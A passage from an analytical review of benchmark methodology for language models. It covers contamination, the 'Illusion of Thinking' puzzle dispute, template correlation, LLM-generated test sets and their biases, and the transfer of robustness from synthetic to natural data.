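The evidence is less complete for newer models. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports that the models it tested in March 2026 handle elementary arithmetic robustly, but that finding covers old problems with new numbers. Zhang and colleagues collected their GSM1k results for commercial models between April and July 2024, before the first reasoning models came out. Without GSM1k scores for the models of 2025 and 2026, it remains possible that some of them have learned the solution steps of GSM8K problems and would do slightly worse on new ones. Testing them now may not settle this, because Zhang and colleagues had promised to publish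 GSM1k by June 2025, and a model trained since its publication may have been trained on it.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Four of the GSM-Symbolic researchers also worked on *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four kinds of generated puzzle. The researchers controlled the difficulty by changing the size of each puzzle, and a simulator checked every move to show where a solution went wrong. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. Close to that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits (64,000 tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1). Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving skills for planning tasks.

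Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three people in all the larger puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the rule for when such puzzles can be solved. With a boat for k people, where k is at most 3, the number of pairs N must satisfy

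N ≤ 2k − 1

With a boat that holds three, the puzzle can be solved for at most five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues also tested larger numbers of pairs and counted every attempt as a failure, so a model that correctly reported that no solution exists would have scored zero.

A simple check would have revealed the mistake. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, so there are at most 2¹³, or 8,192, positions, and a program can search them all almost instantly. The simulator checked whether each move was legal, but nobody had used a program to check whether a solution existed. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* repeated the experiment with only solvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues have since set aside the puzzles with six or more pairs and kept their results for the smaller ones.

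Lawsen's second objection concerned the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A solution with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Lawsen estimated 10 tokens per move. By that estimate, 12 disks require 4,095 moves and about 41,000 tokens, and 13 disks require about 82,000 tokens. A model with a limit of 64,000 tokens therefore could not have written out a solution for 13 or more disks.

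But this limit can't explain most of the failures. Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapsed before nine disks for most models, when a complete solution would have taken only about 5,000 tokens. He argues that the models chose to stop early, and cites a social-media post in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long", though one post isn't enough to establish how often this happened.

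Small errors are another possible explanation. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.999, it will write a flawless 5,000-token solution in less than 1% of attempts. Lawsen gives the same kind of calculation but objects that it assumes a model can't recognise and adapt to its limits. The calculation does show that a model could know the method and still score almost zero because it gets one token in a thousand wrong.

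Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he admits that he ran too few trials for a firm statistical result. Writing the program also tests something different from writing out the moves, because the program is a standard exercise that a model may have memorised, while the moves require carrying out a procedure without an error. Shojaee and colleagues showed that the models were bad at writing out the moves, which matters to anyone who relies on a model for long procedures, but this result is weak evidence that the models couldn't find the method.

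In a third puzzle, Blocks World, the prompt asked for the shortest sequence of moves that rearranges a set of blocks, but the simulator accepted any sequence that worked. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding a short one, which is fairly easy. Models that followed the instructions may therefore have spent effort looking for the shortest solution even though this did not affect their score.

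### How many items a template is worth

Even if every item is valid, a generated test can appear more precise than it is. Suppose a tester writes 20 templates and generates 100 items from each, 2,000 in total. If the items were independent and the model answered half of them correctly, the 95% interval would be about 2.2 points either way. But a model that can solve one item from a template can probably solve the others, so each extra item adds little information. With k templates, m items from each and a correlation of ρ between results from the same template, the number of independent items that would give the same precision is

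effective items = k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, the 2,000 items are worth 2,000 / 20.8, or about 96, and the interval widens to 10 points either way. Generating more items from the same templates hardly helps, because the result can never exceed k / ρ, which is 100 here. Writing more templates does help:

| Templates | Items from each | Effective items | 95% interval at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
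| 20 | 100 | 96 | ± 10.0 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 100 | ± 9.8 points |
| 40 | 50 | 185 | ± 7.2 points |
| 200 | 10 | 714 | ± 3.7 points |

A correlation of 0.2 is realistic, and perhaps low. The GSM-Symbolic results allow a rough estimate, because each of the 50 versions has one item from every template. If a model always solves some templates and never solves others, its score will hardly vary between versions. The correlation is therefore about

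ρ = 1 − (actual standard deviation / standard deviation expected by chance)²

For Phi-3.5-mini, the two figures are 3.38 and 3.83 points, which gives a correlation of 0.22. For Gemma2-9b-it, they are 2.99 and 4.07, which gives 0.46. At these correlations, the 5,000 questions in GSM-Symbolic are equivalent to about 420 independent questions for the first model and 210 for the second.

How much this matters depends on the claim. A tester who only wants to know how well a model does on these 20 templates can use the narrow interval. A tester making a claim about school maths in general needs the wide one, because other templates might have been easier or harder. When the claim is about a drop in score between two versions of the same templates, part of the difference in difficulty between templates cancels out, and the precision depends on how much the drop varies from template to template.

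Testers can account for this by resampling whole templates instead of single items when they calculate an interval, as Długosz and colleagues and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* did. This corrects the interval but doesn't narrow it. In the example above, narrowing it from 10 points to 3.7 with the same number of items requires 180 more templates, each of which someone has to write and check.

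## Tests written by language models

A tester who works with templates has to write a new one for every new kind of problem. A language model can work from a short description and give each test item its own situation and wording, but it doesn't guarantee the correct answer to each item as a template does.

### From a specification to a finished test

Testers usually work in four steps. First, they write down the skill to be tested, the format and what counts as a valid item. Next, they have a model write more candidates than they need. They then filter the candidates with further model calls, each checking one requirement. Finally, people or models answer the remaining questions, and the testers keep those with a clear answer.

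Gill and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model of early 2024, write new versions of two crowdsourced reading tests, CondaQA (on negation) and DROP (on numbers). They first prompted the model with the instructions the crowdworkers had received, but only 3 of the first 16 CondaQA questions were valid. They then used a prompt that split the task into stages: find what the passage negates, undo the negation, consider the consequences, and write a question. With this prompt, 6 of 16 questions were valid.

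Most of the later improvement came from over-generation, in which the model wrote eight questions for each passage and the researchers kept the first one that passed every filter. One filter removed questions that weren't about the negation, and another removed questions that revealed the negation by restating it. This brought the number of valid questions to 13 of 16. Adding examples of different kinds of reasoning to the prompt helped with DROP, but on CondaQA it cut the number back to 6.

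In samples of more than 100 questions each, one of the researchers judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. The same DROP prompt had earlier produced 16 valid questions out of 16. A prompt whose questions are valid 88.7% of the time will produce 16 out of 16 about one time in seven, and a tester who tries many prompts on small samples will tend to choose one that scored above its true rate.

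Contrast sets multiply the losses, because every part of a set has to be valid. A CondaQA bundle has a question and three edited passages. One edit rewords the negation, one changes what it applies to, and one removes it. GPT-4-Turbo's edits were valid in 96.5%, 88.6% and 98.2% of cases. If the faults are independent of one another, the share of fully valid bundles is

0.728 × 0.965 × 0.886 × 0.982 = 61%

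For DROP, where an edit adds a step to the question, only 65% of the edits were valid, so about 58% of the pairs would be usable.

The method is attractive mainly because it is cheap. Gill and colleagues found generation orders of magnitude cheaper than crowdsourcing, but they still needed people to establish the answers. They paid $1,744 for 1,242 answers, or about $4.20 for a question that three people answered. Privacy is another reason to use the method. Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, mention healthcare and banking, where privacy rules can prevent a company from testing on its own records.

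A language model can also write rare cases, such as double negatives, on request, but the tester then has few natural examples to compare them with. Practitioners in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) called validation a consistent bottleneck because they mostly checked data by hand, and the scale and rare scenarios that made generated data attractive also made it hard to check.

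### CondaQA and DROP, written twice

Gill and colleagues asked 16 language-technology researchers and doctoral students whether a generated item or the human-written original better followed the dataset's guidelines. The raters didn't know which version a person had written. They preferred the generated paraphrase edits in 32.3% of cases and the human ones in 19.3%, and rated the rest as equally good or equally bad. For CondaQA questions, they preferred the generated versions in 35.5% of cases and the human ones in 32.3%, a difference of one question in a sample of about 31. For the DROP edits, they preferred the human versions in 34.4% of cases and the generated ones in 18.8%.

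The generated items did much better when Gill and colleagues counted only those that both the reviewer and one of the study's researchers considered valid. Generated CondaQA questions then won by 53.3% to 20.0%. But this selection favours the generator, because it removes the faulty generated items and keeps the faulty human ones. The full results suggest only that the generated items followed the guidelines about as well as the human ones.

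Gill and colleagues then tested five models on both versions. From the generated version, they used only items that a researcher had judged valid and for which at least two of three people gave the same answer. For CondaQA, the table shows the percentage of bundles in which a model answered the question correctly for all four passages. For DROP, it shows the F1 score, which measures how closely the words in the model's answer match those in the correct answer. A perfect match scores 100.

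| Model | CondaQA bundles, human | CondaQA bundles, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

All five models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated DROP questions. On CondaQA, three of the five did better on the generated bundles, and all five did better on the generated questions when they were given only the original passage.

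The questions written about one passage, on the southern pole star Sigma Octantis, suggest why. It describes the star as more than one degree from the pole and barely visible on a clear night. The crowdworker asked whether inexperienced sailors could easily use the star to find their direction to within one degree on a cloudless night. To answer, a reader has to combine both facts with some knowledge of navigation. GPT-4-Turbo generated a question about whether navigators could rely on the star under cloudy skies or in light-polluted areas. Anyone can answer that without the passage. The generated questions were also shorter, averaging 18 words compared with 27.

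The filters may also have made the test easier. Suppose half of the valid candidates are hard. If a filter accepts 90% of the easy ones but only 45% of the hard ones because it misjudges many of them, hard questions will make up just a third of the finished test. Gill and colleagues leave open whether their step-by-step prompts and filters raised validity but lowered difficulty.

The DROP result is weaker than it looks, because most of GPT-4o's 23-point difference depends on which human-written questions the researchers used. They took these questions from the contrast sets because they needed questions with human edits, and the questions turned out to be unusually hard. On 1,000 ordinary DROP questions, GPT-4o scored 83.1, almost the same as its 84.8 on the generated ones. The researchers found that the share of questions with numerical answers did not explain the difficulty.

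On CondaQA's original passages, o3-mini scored 72.4% on both the small human-written sample and the full development set, and 83.1% on the generated questions. The human-written sample and the generated set each had fewer than 60 questions, so the 10.7-point difference between them is about 1.4 standard errors. The generated questions were probably easier, but the study is too small to show by how much.

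### Kendall's tau

An easier test can still be useful for choosing between models if it puts them in the right order. Kendall's tau measures this kind of ranking agreement by comparing the models two at a time. A pair is concordant if the same model is ahead on both tests and discordant if the order is reversed. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among P pairs in total, and T₁ and T₂ pairs tied on the first and second test,

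τ = (C − D) / √((P − T₁)(P − T₂))

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 on average if they are unrelated.

In the CondaQA columns above, Llama-3.3-70B falls from first place to last. Five models make ten pairs. The two versions agree on 3 of them, all involving o3-mini, and disagree on 6. GPT-4-Turbo and Qwen2.5-72B are tied on the human version. This gives

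τ = (3 − 6) / √(9 × 10) = −0.32

Going by this row, choosing a model by its score on the generated test would have been worse than picking one at random, but five models are too few to establish that. Two random rankings of five models disagree on at least six of the ten pairs about 41% of the time. Llama's scores also come from small samples. They correspond to 22 of 43 bundles and 16 of 44, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors.

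The ranking also depended on whether each model saw all the passages of a bundle in one conversation, as in the results above, or each passage in a separate one. When Gill and colleagues repeated the test with separate conversations, Llama's score on the human version fell from 51.2% to 27.9%, and tau for the same measure was +0.53. A large part of the apparent reversal therefore came from one model's ability to use earlier passages in the conversation.

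On DROP, the F1 scores rank the five models in the same order on the generated and human-written versions, so tau is 1. Two random orders of five models would match only once in 120 times. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. Their CondaQA results give a reason for caution, but the DROP ranking is evidence against their conclusion, and neither dataset is enough to decide the question.

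More models would help. If two tests are unrelated, the standard error of tau for n models is approximately

√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

The standard deviation of Kendall's tau between two unrelated rankings is 0.41 for 5 models and 0.16 for 20. With 5 models, only near-perfect agreement or reversal can be distinguished from chance, but with 20, a tau of about 0.32 is enough.

### Agreement on different tasks

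Maheshwari and colleagues compared generated and existing tests on three tasks, with two datasets for each. The tasks were intent detection (deciding what a user wants, such as a list of flights), text similarity (rating how close two sentences are in meaning) and named entity recognition (finding names in a text and labelling each as a person, place, party and so on). Six models, two each from the GPT, Llama and Mixtral families, wrote a version of every test and then took all of them.

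The researchers measured ranking agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1. The table shows this correlation for scores averaged over the six generated versions. The last column shows the root-mean-square difference between generated and original scores, where a perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Task and measure | Rank correlation | Typical difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
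| SNIPS | Intent detection, F1 | 0.94 | below 0.07 |
| ATIS | Intent detection, F1 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Headlines | Text similarity, correlation with human ratings | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Tweets-News | Text similarity, correlation with human ratings | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Literature | Names, exact match | 0.77 | below 0.07 |
| Politics | Names, exact match | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Politics | Names, partial match | 0.20 | 0.14 |

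On ATIS, a dataset of questions about flights, the generated tests ranked the models almost perfectly, but the scores were off by about 24 points. A tester could use such a test to choose a model but not to estimate how often the model will fail.

Maheshwari and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement on names to the complexity of the task, since a sentence can contain several names and the model has to mark the boundaries of each one correctly. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the correlation for the politics texts is 0.71 with one scoring method and 0.20 with another. With only six models, a correlation below about 0.89 is not significant at the usual 5% level, so only the intent-detection results in the table clearly differ from chance. The generators' prompts also included real items, which a tester without access to real data could not provide.

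The answer can also depend on what the tester wants to rank. Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program (the retriever) finds relevant passages in the company's documents and a language model (the generator) writes an answer from them. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) used GPT-4o to write 100 questions for each of four document collections and compared them with questions from people. For the two collections from the software company Pega, the human questions were queries that employees had typed into an internal assistant.

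One experiment compared four retriever settings with the same language model. Three passed on 1, 5 or 10 passages, and the fourth removed the minimum relevance score. The settings ranked in much the same order on both kinds of question. Tau averaged 0.84 across the collections with BLEU, which scores an answer by the word sequences it shares with a reference answer, and 0.67 with two other measures. This ranking was fairly easy to get right, because the settings that supplied more text generally did better on both tests.

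In the other experiment, van Elburg and colleagues kept the retriever the same and compared five language models. Agreement was low for many combinations of collection and measure, and sometimes negative. They suggest that differences in style matter more when different models write the answers, and that questions and reference answers from GPT-4o may favour GPT-4o. They could not test either explanation. The human standard also carried some model style, because experts had made the Pega reference answers by editing the assistant's own replies.

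Even in the retriever experiment, the generated and human questions produced different rankings on one measure, context precision, which measures whether the relevant passages come first in the search results. Its average tau was only 0.08. Retrieving a single passage was usually enough for the generated questions but did clearly worse on most sets of human questions. Van Elburg and colleagues had asked GPT-4o to write questions it could answer from a given document, so the wording of a question often matched the passage that answered it. People who don't know the documents ask vaguer questions, such as "What is a query in data connection?" A company that relied on the generated questions for this measure could conclude that its assistant needs only one passage.

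### Inflated scores and favoured models

A generated test can raise every model's score, or it can favour some models over others. If all scores rise equally, the ranking stays the same, but a robustness test can still understate how much a model's score drops. Suppose a model scores 90% on a human-written reference set and would score 78% on a human-written changed set. If the changed set is instead generated and 10 points easier, the model scores 88%, and the 12-point drop appears as 2 points. Testers can avoid this by having the same generator write both sets or by editing existing items, as FLUKE does.

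Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, looked for both effects in a test of search engines. Of the 82 queries in the test, people wrote 51, GPT-4 wrote 18 and an older model, T5, wrote 13. Human experts and GPT-4 both judged how relevant the retrieved passages were. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the search engines' scores to separate the influence of the judge, the query and the type of search engine.

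Nearly every type of search system scored higher when GPT-4 judged the results than when people did. The estimated increase was 0.207 in NDCG and 0.069 in MAP, two measures of search quality that range from 0 to 1. When people judged the results, systems also scored higher on queries GPT-4 wrote than on the others, by 0.059 in NDCG and 0.030 in MAP.

The evidence that GPT-4 favoured systems like itself is much weaker. When GPT-4 was the judge, GPT-based search engines gained an extra 0.032 on MAP, but their extra 0.018 on NDCG was not significant. Systems that combined GPT with T5 lost 0.027 on MAP. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that synthetic collections often overrate systems based on language models. This is true of the systems' absolute scores, but their rankings still agreed moderately to strongly with those from the human test. The study's statistical model also has no term for GPT-based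 systems on GPT-written queries, so it can't show whether a search engine gains when a related model writes the queries.

Maheshwari and colleagues measured that effect directly for their six models. They first calculated a model's advantage on a test, its score minus the average score of all six models, and then

bias factor = advantage on its own test − average advantage on the tests that other models wrote

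Subtracting the average matters because some generators write easier tests than others. If a model scores 5 points above average on its own test and 2 points above average on the others, its bias factor is 3 points, or 0.03.

Maheshwari and colleagues report that smaller models do better on items they generated themselves and larger ones don't, but only the two Mixtral models fit this pattern. The smaller Mixtral model had an average bias factor of 0.061 and the larger 0.016. Most of the smaller model's bias comes from one dataset of tweets, without which its average would be 0.030. In the GPT family, the larger model had the higher average (0.033 against 0.019). Both Llama models did slightly worse on their own items than on others'. The published average for the larger Llama model, −0.095, is the sum of its six results, and the mean is −0.016.

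Gill and colleagues' results suggest that generated items may favour models from the same family as the one that wrote them. GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote the items, gained 6 points on the generated CondaQA bundles. OpenAI's other two models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, each gained about 10 points, while Llama lost 15 and Qwen lost 1. With separate conversations, the OpenAI models again gained and the other two did not. But on DROP, Llama gained the most in F1 of the five models, so an advantage from OpenAI's shared style can't fully explain the results.

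### Shortcuts in generated text

A language model can reproduce crowdworkers' shortcuts even without their time pressure, because its training text contains them. The experiment with GPT-4's inference hypotheses suggested that a model can even make these shortcuts stronger.

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, examined whether a shortcut in human-written data carries over into generated data. They trained Llama 2 on MultiNLI and had it write 1.8 million new sentence pairs. They then counted the pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the kind of word overlap that HANS tests for.

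| Label | Pairs with overlap in MultiNLI | Pairs with overlap in generated data |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1.64% | 3.85% |
| Neutral | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| Contradiction | 0.13% | 0.24% |

Overlap was more than twice as common in the generated data than in MultiNLI, but Zhang and Pavlick call its correlation with the label only slightly stronger. Among pairs with overlap, 90% were entailments in MultiNLI and 92% in the generated data.

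The direct effect on a test score would be small, because pairs with overlap are rare. A model that always answered "entailment" when it saw overlap would get about 13 items in a thousand right that way in the generated data and 5 or 6 in MultiNLI. The larger risk is that the test has almost no items that would expose this habit, because only about 1 generated pair in 800 has overlap and a label other than "entailment".

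Zhang and Pavlick expected training on the generated pairs to make models rely more on overlap, but they found no consistent increase. Accuracy on the misleading HANS items fell towards zero only when they selected the data so that every entailment pair had overlap and no other pair did. Their generator was a small model trained on MultiNLI, so the figures for current models could be higher or lower.

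A lack of variety may do more harm than any one shortcut. In *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2023), researchers trained classifiers on real and generated text for ten kinds of task. The classifiers learned the generated text faster and were more prone to overfit it, meaning they learned details of the training items that don't carry over to new ones. The researchers took this as a sign that the generated text was less diverse. Low diversity in a test makes the score look more precise than it is, just as drawing many items from one template does.

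### The circularity objection

Critics also object that generated tests are circular. A generator can only write inputs of kinds it has learned something about, and the model under test has usually learned from much the same web text. The test is therefore least likely to include inputs that neither model has learned about, which are the ones most likely to cause failures in use.

A model can fail a test it wrote, so the strongest form of the objection is false. GPT-4-Turbo answered every question correctly in only 45.5% of the CondaQA bundles it had written. A model can write a question about a negation without being able to work out the answer. People had to supply the answers, though, because otherwise GPT-4-Turbo's mistakes would have ended up in the answer key, and models that made the same mistakes would have scored well.

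The objection is much stronger for coverage. A way of writing that the generator rarely produces will be as scarce in the test as a dialect is in a test drawn from a filtered corpus. A tester who knows about the gap can ask the generator for more examples of that writing, but generating more items of the same kind won't reveal a gap nobody suspects.

Dialects are a difficult case even when the tester knows about the gap. A model that has seen little African American English might respond to a request for it with standard English plus a few well-known features. Another model may handle that imitation easily, so the tester might report a 5-point drop in performance when the drop for real speakers would be 30 points. Filtering the tests with a model that learned from the same text wouldn't catch the problem, because that model would accept the imitation as authentic.

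It is unclear how large this effect is in practice, because the comparisons of generated and human-written tests described above don't involve dialects. A practitioner warns in hamel.dev's *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (2025) that generated samples of dialects and less common languages are often unrealistic and that tests based on them won't reflect actual performance, but this is one person's experience. A study could check the claim by having speakers of a dialect write one version of a test and a model write another.

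### Stronger generators, harder items and human checks

GPT-4-Turbo is now an old model, and better generators may write better tests. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, examined this for conversational agents, models that handle customers' requests under a company's rules. Five models, from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-5.4, wrote test tasks for an airline and a shop, 975 in all. (GPT-4o completed the final stages of every task, because the weaker models couldn't do so reliably.)

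GPT-5.4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Flash then judged each task in separate calls. They rated from 1 to 10 how well the expected behaviour fitted the customer's request and the company's rules, and counted the rules that the request would break. For example, a customer might ask to remove a passenger from a booking when the rules allow changes to passengers' details but not to the number of passengers. A test with many such requests scores higher, because it checks whether the agent refuses when it should.

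Tests written by stronger models generally scored higher. For the airline, the strong, medium and weak generators ranked in the expected order on every measure, and for the shop, 92% of the comparisons came out as expected. The ratings fell when the researchers swapped the expected behaviours of some tasks. One person also rated 50 of the tasks, and those ratings correlated with the models' ratings at between 0.32 and 0.67.

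These results show that other models, and to a moderate degree a person, prefer tasks written by stronger models. Koren and colleagues didn't run any agents on the tasks, so the results don't show that the tasks rank agents as a human-made test would. The measures also seem to depend on style, since the airline tasks of τ³-bench, which people had written and corrected, scored about as low as the tasks from the two smallest Llama models. Koren and colleagues attribute this partly to format. The people who wrote the airline tasks recorded only the correct outcome, while strong models described every step the agent should take, and the judges marked down the missing steps.

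The requests in τ³-bench broke only 0.4 to 0.6 rules on average, compared with 1.5 to 2.3 in the tests from the strongest generators. The generated tasks may therefore be harder, but a customer who breaks two rules in one request may also be unusual. Without a comparison with real requests, the count doesn't show which test is better. Koren and colleagues do mention that the developers of the generation pipeline had compared agents' performance on its tasks with their performance on an earlier version of τ-bench, which provides evidence that the ratings can't.

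Testers can also make difficulty an explicit goal. Data Swarms, a method from 2025, tunes a group of generators towards objectives such as writing problems that the tested models get wrong. This addresses the complaint that generated items are too easy, but rewarding items that a model fails also rewards faulty items. Suppose 10% of the candidates have a wrong answer recorded, and a model fails 20% of the sound items and all of the faulty ones. If the tester keeps only the items that the model fails, the share of faulty ones rises to

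0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 36%

Gill and colleagues think that optimising their prompts for difficulty would take a lot of human work, because models can't yet reliably validate and answer their own questions. They also point out that it would turn the process into adversarial construction, which selects for one model's weaknesses. A harder test could then agree less closely with a human-written test than an easy one does.

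Maheshwari and colleagues suggest having several models write versions of a test and averaging the scores. This protects a tester who doesn't know in advance which generator suits the task, but it can't remove a fault that the generators share. On the politics texts with partial matching, rank correlations for the individual generators ranged from 0.09 to 0.71, and the correlation for the averaged scores was only 0.20.

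Human checking fixes wrong answers and unclear questions, but it doesn't make a test harder or more varied. In Gill and colleagues' study, the generated items were still easier after people had checked every one. Checkers see one item at a time, so they can confirm that a question about cloudy skies is valid without noticing that few questions in the test require careful reading.

People can contribute more by labelling a sample used to calibrate the test. Van Elburg and colleagues describe ARES, a 2024 system for testing RAG that combines generated questions with about 150 human-labelled examples for each subject area. ARES uses the examples to correct the models that judge the answers. Van Elburg and colleagues report that its developers found high agreement between its rankings and the true ones across datasets. This agreement is better evidence than ratings of individual items, but it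 may depend on the human labels, and van Elburg and colleagues warn that it may not hold for tests that rely on generated data alone.

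## Whether failures on generated data also appear on natural data

A generated test can rank models correctly and still lead a developer to fix the wrong fault. Suppose a model scores 12 points lower when a program adds spelling mistakes to the input. The developer retrains it on misspelled text, and the gap shrinks to 2 points. Users benefit only if the model also got better at handling the mistakes people actually make. To find out, researchers must measure the same weakness on both generated and natural data. The largest experiment of this kind involves image classifiers, programs that name the object in a photograph.

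### Altered photographs and new ones

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, by Taori, Dave and colleagues, reports tests of 204 models under 213 conditions. All the models sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard benchmark. In the paper, a shift is synthetic if it comes from altering existing photographs and natural if the photographs are unaltered. Some synthetic shifts add noise, blur or simulated fog, and others are adversarial, meaning that a program calculates the alterations to make the model fail. One natural test, ImageNetV2, consists of new photographs collected in an attempt to reproduce ImageNet's test set.

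Even the synthetic tests start from real photographs, so their closest equivalent in language is editing existing sentences, as FLUKE does, rather than having a model write text from scratch.

Taori and colleagues compared the models by effective robustness, which is accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy predicted from the standard data. They based the prediction on a line fitted to 78 models with no special robustness training. For ImageNetV2, the fit was almost perfect (an r² of 1.00 after rounding), so a standard model's accuracy on the old photographs predicted its accuracy on the new ones almost exactly.

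Suppose the line predicts 78% on the new photographs for a model that scores 90% on the old ones, and 68% for a model that scores 80%. A developer takes a model with scores of 90% and 78% and trains it to resist noise. It now scores 80% and 75%. The gap between its scores has shrunk from 12 points to 5, and its effective robustness has risen from zero to 7 points (75 − 68). But its accuracy on the new photographs has fallen by 3 points. Taori and colleagues call this change relative robustness, and they consider a technique useful only if it improves both measures.

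On a test that uses neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist adversarial changes averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness and −8.5 points of relative robustness.

Image models' robustness to altered photographs hardly predicted their robustness to new ones. Among models with robustness training or extra data, robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, accounting for about 6% of the variation between models. For adversarial changes, the correlation was −0.05.

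These correlations are low partly because hardly any model had much effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so there was little variation to predict. Even training on far more data reduced the drop only from 8.6 to 7.5 points at best. The experiment therefore shows that the techniques of 2020 did not help with this shift, but it is weaker evidence about whether a technique that did help would also score well on altered photographs.

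Taori and colleagues also tested each alteration separately and found that robustness to brightness changes or blur predicted robustness to new photographs better than robustness to most other alterations did. But training models on brightened or blurred images did not make them substantially more robust to new photographs. A generated test can therefore help developers predict which models will do well on natural data without helping them improve those models.

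### Real blur, paintings and French shopfronts

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, objected that existing natural tests change many things at once. They cited an analysis of ImageNetV2 which estimated that correcting for biases in how the dataset was built would shrink the drop in accuracy from 11–14 points to 3.6. A model's poor score on natural photographs can therefore partly reflect how the photographs were chosen.

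The researchers built tests in which the cause of the difficulty was clearer. For one test, they collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. Every technique that had helped with simulated damage, including simulated blur, also helped with these photographs.

Another test, ImageNet-R, contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 kinds of object. A standard model misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs of those objects and 63.9% of the renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues then trained the same type of model on both ordinary and artificially distorted photographs. Its error rate fell to 53.2% on renditions and stayed about the same on ordinary photographs, at 8.0%. Training on the distorted photographs therefore improved accuracy on natural images that the distortions weren't designed to imitate.

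The same approach barely helped when the natural difference was geographic. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models to recognise types of business from photographs of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. A standard model had an error rate of 27.2% on new photographs from those countries and 56.7% on photographs from France. The best distortion technique reduced the error rate on the French photographs only to 55.4%. On photographs of clothing that varied in size, viewpoint and how much of the item was hidden, no technique improved results much beyond what the model's ordinary accuracy would predict.

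Hendrycks and colleagues call their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which is too strong given the results for shopfronts and clothing. The results support the narrower conclusion that a model trained on distorted images relies less on texture, because distorting an image changes its texture. This helps the model recognise a dog in a painting but doesn't teach it what a French pharmacy looks like.

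The two groups disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. They differ mainly on how far to generalise from ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-R. In a later version of their study, Taori and colleagues include ImageNet-R and report an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the same combination of distortions.

### Models that may have seen the paintings

On ImageNet-R, a model first trained on about a billion Instagram images had an error rate of 24.2%, compared with 57.5% for the same type of model without that training. This result looks far better than anything distortion achieved. It could be a large gain in robustness, or the model may have already seen similar kinds of images in training. Instagram is full of paintings and drawings, which ImageNet's makers had told their annotators to exclude.

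Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that they can't decide between these explanations without examining the training images. They note that extra training on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million images, reduced the error rate only from 63.9% to 62.8%. That suggests the content of the Instagram images mattered more than their number. However, there were about 70 times as many Instagram images, and the model trained on them was also larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either content or number. A cleaner experiment would remove the paintings and drawings from the web images, retrain the model and see how much of the gain remained.

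Effective robustness doesn't separate the two explanations either. A model that has seen thousands of painted dogs will score above the line, as will a model with a more general grasp of dogs. Taori and colleagues report effective robustness of up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R for models with extra training data, and familiarity could account for some of it. The misspelled patents in C4 create the same problem for tests of language models.

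### Swapping names in generated and real sentences

According to Taori and colleagues, Belinkov and Bisk similarly found that robustness to artificial word substitutions in language carried over to natural ones only to a limited extent. A more recent study of names found much closer agreement between results on generated and natural data.

In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) tested whether a model judges a sentence differently when the name in it changes. They had GPT-5.1 write sentences with a placeholder, X, for the name. In one, country X publishes an ambitious plan, but "its funding claims collapsed when partners requested verification". The correct label for the country's action is "not credible" whichever country X is, so any change in the model's answer when the name changes is a robustness failure.

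To measure the effect, they gave "credible" a value of 2 and "not credible" a value of 1. A country's score on a sentence is the average of these values, weighted by the probabilities that the model assigns to the two labels. They then compared it with the scores of all countries on the same sentence:

bias score = (score for this country − mean score) / standard deviation across countries

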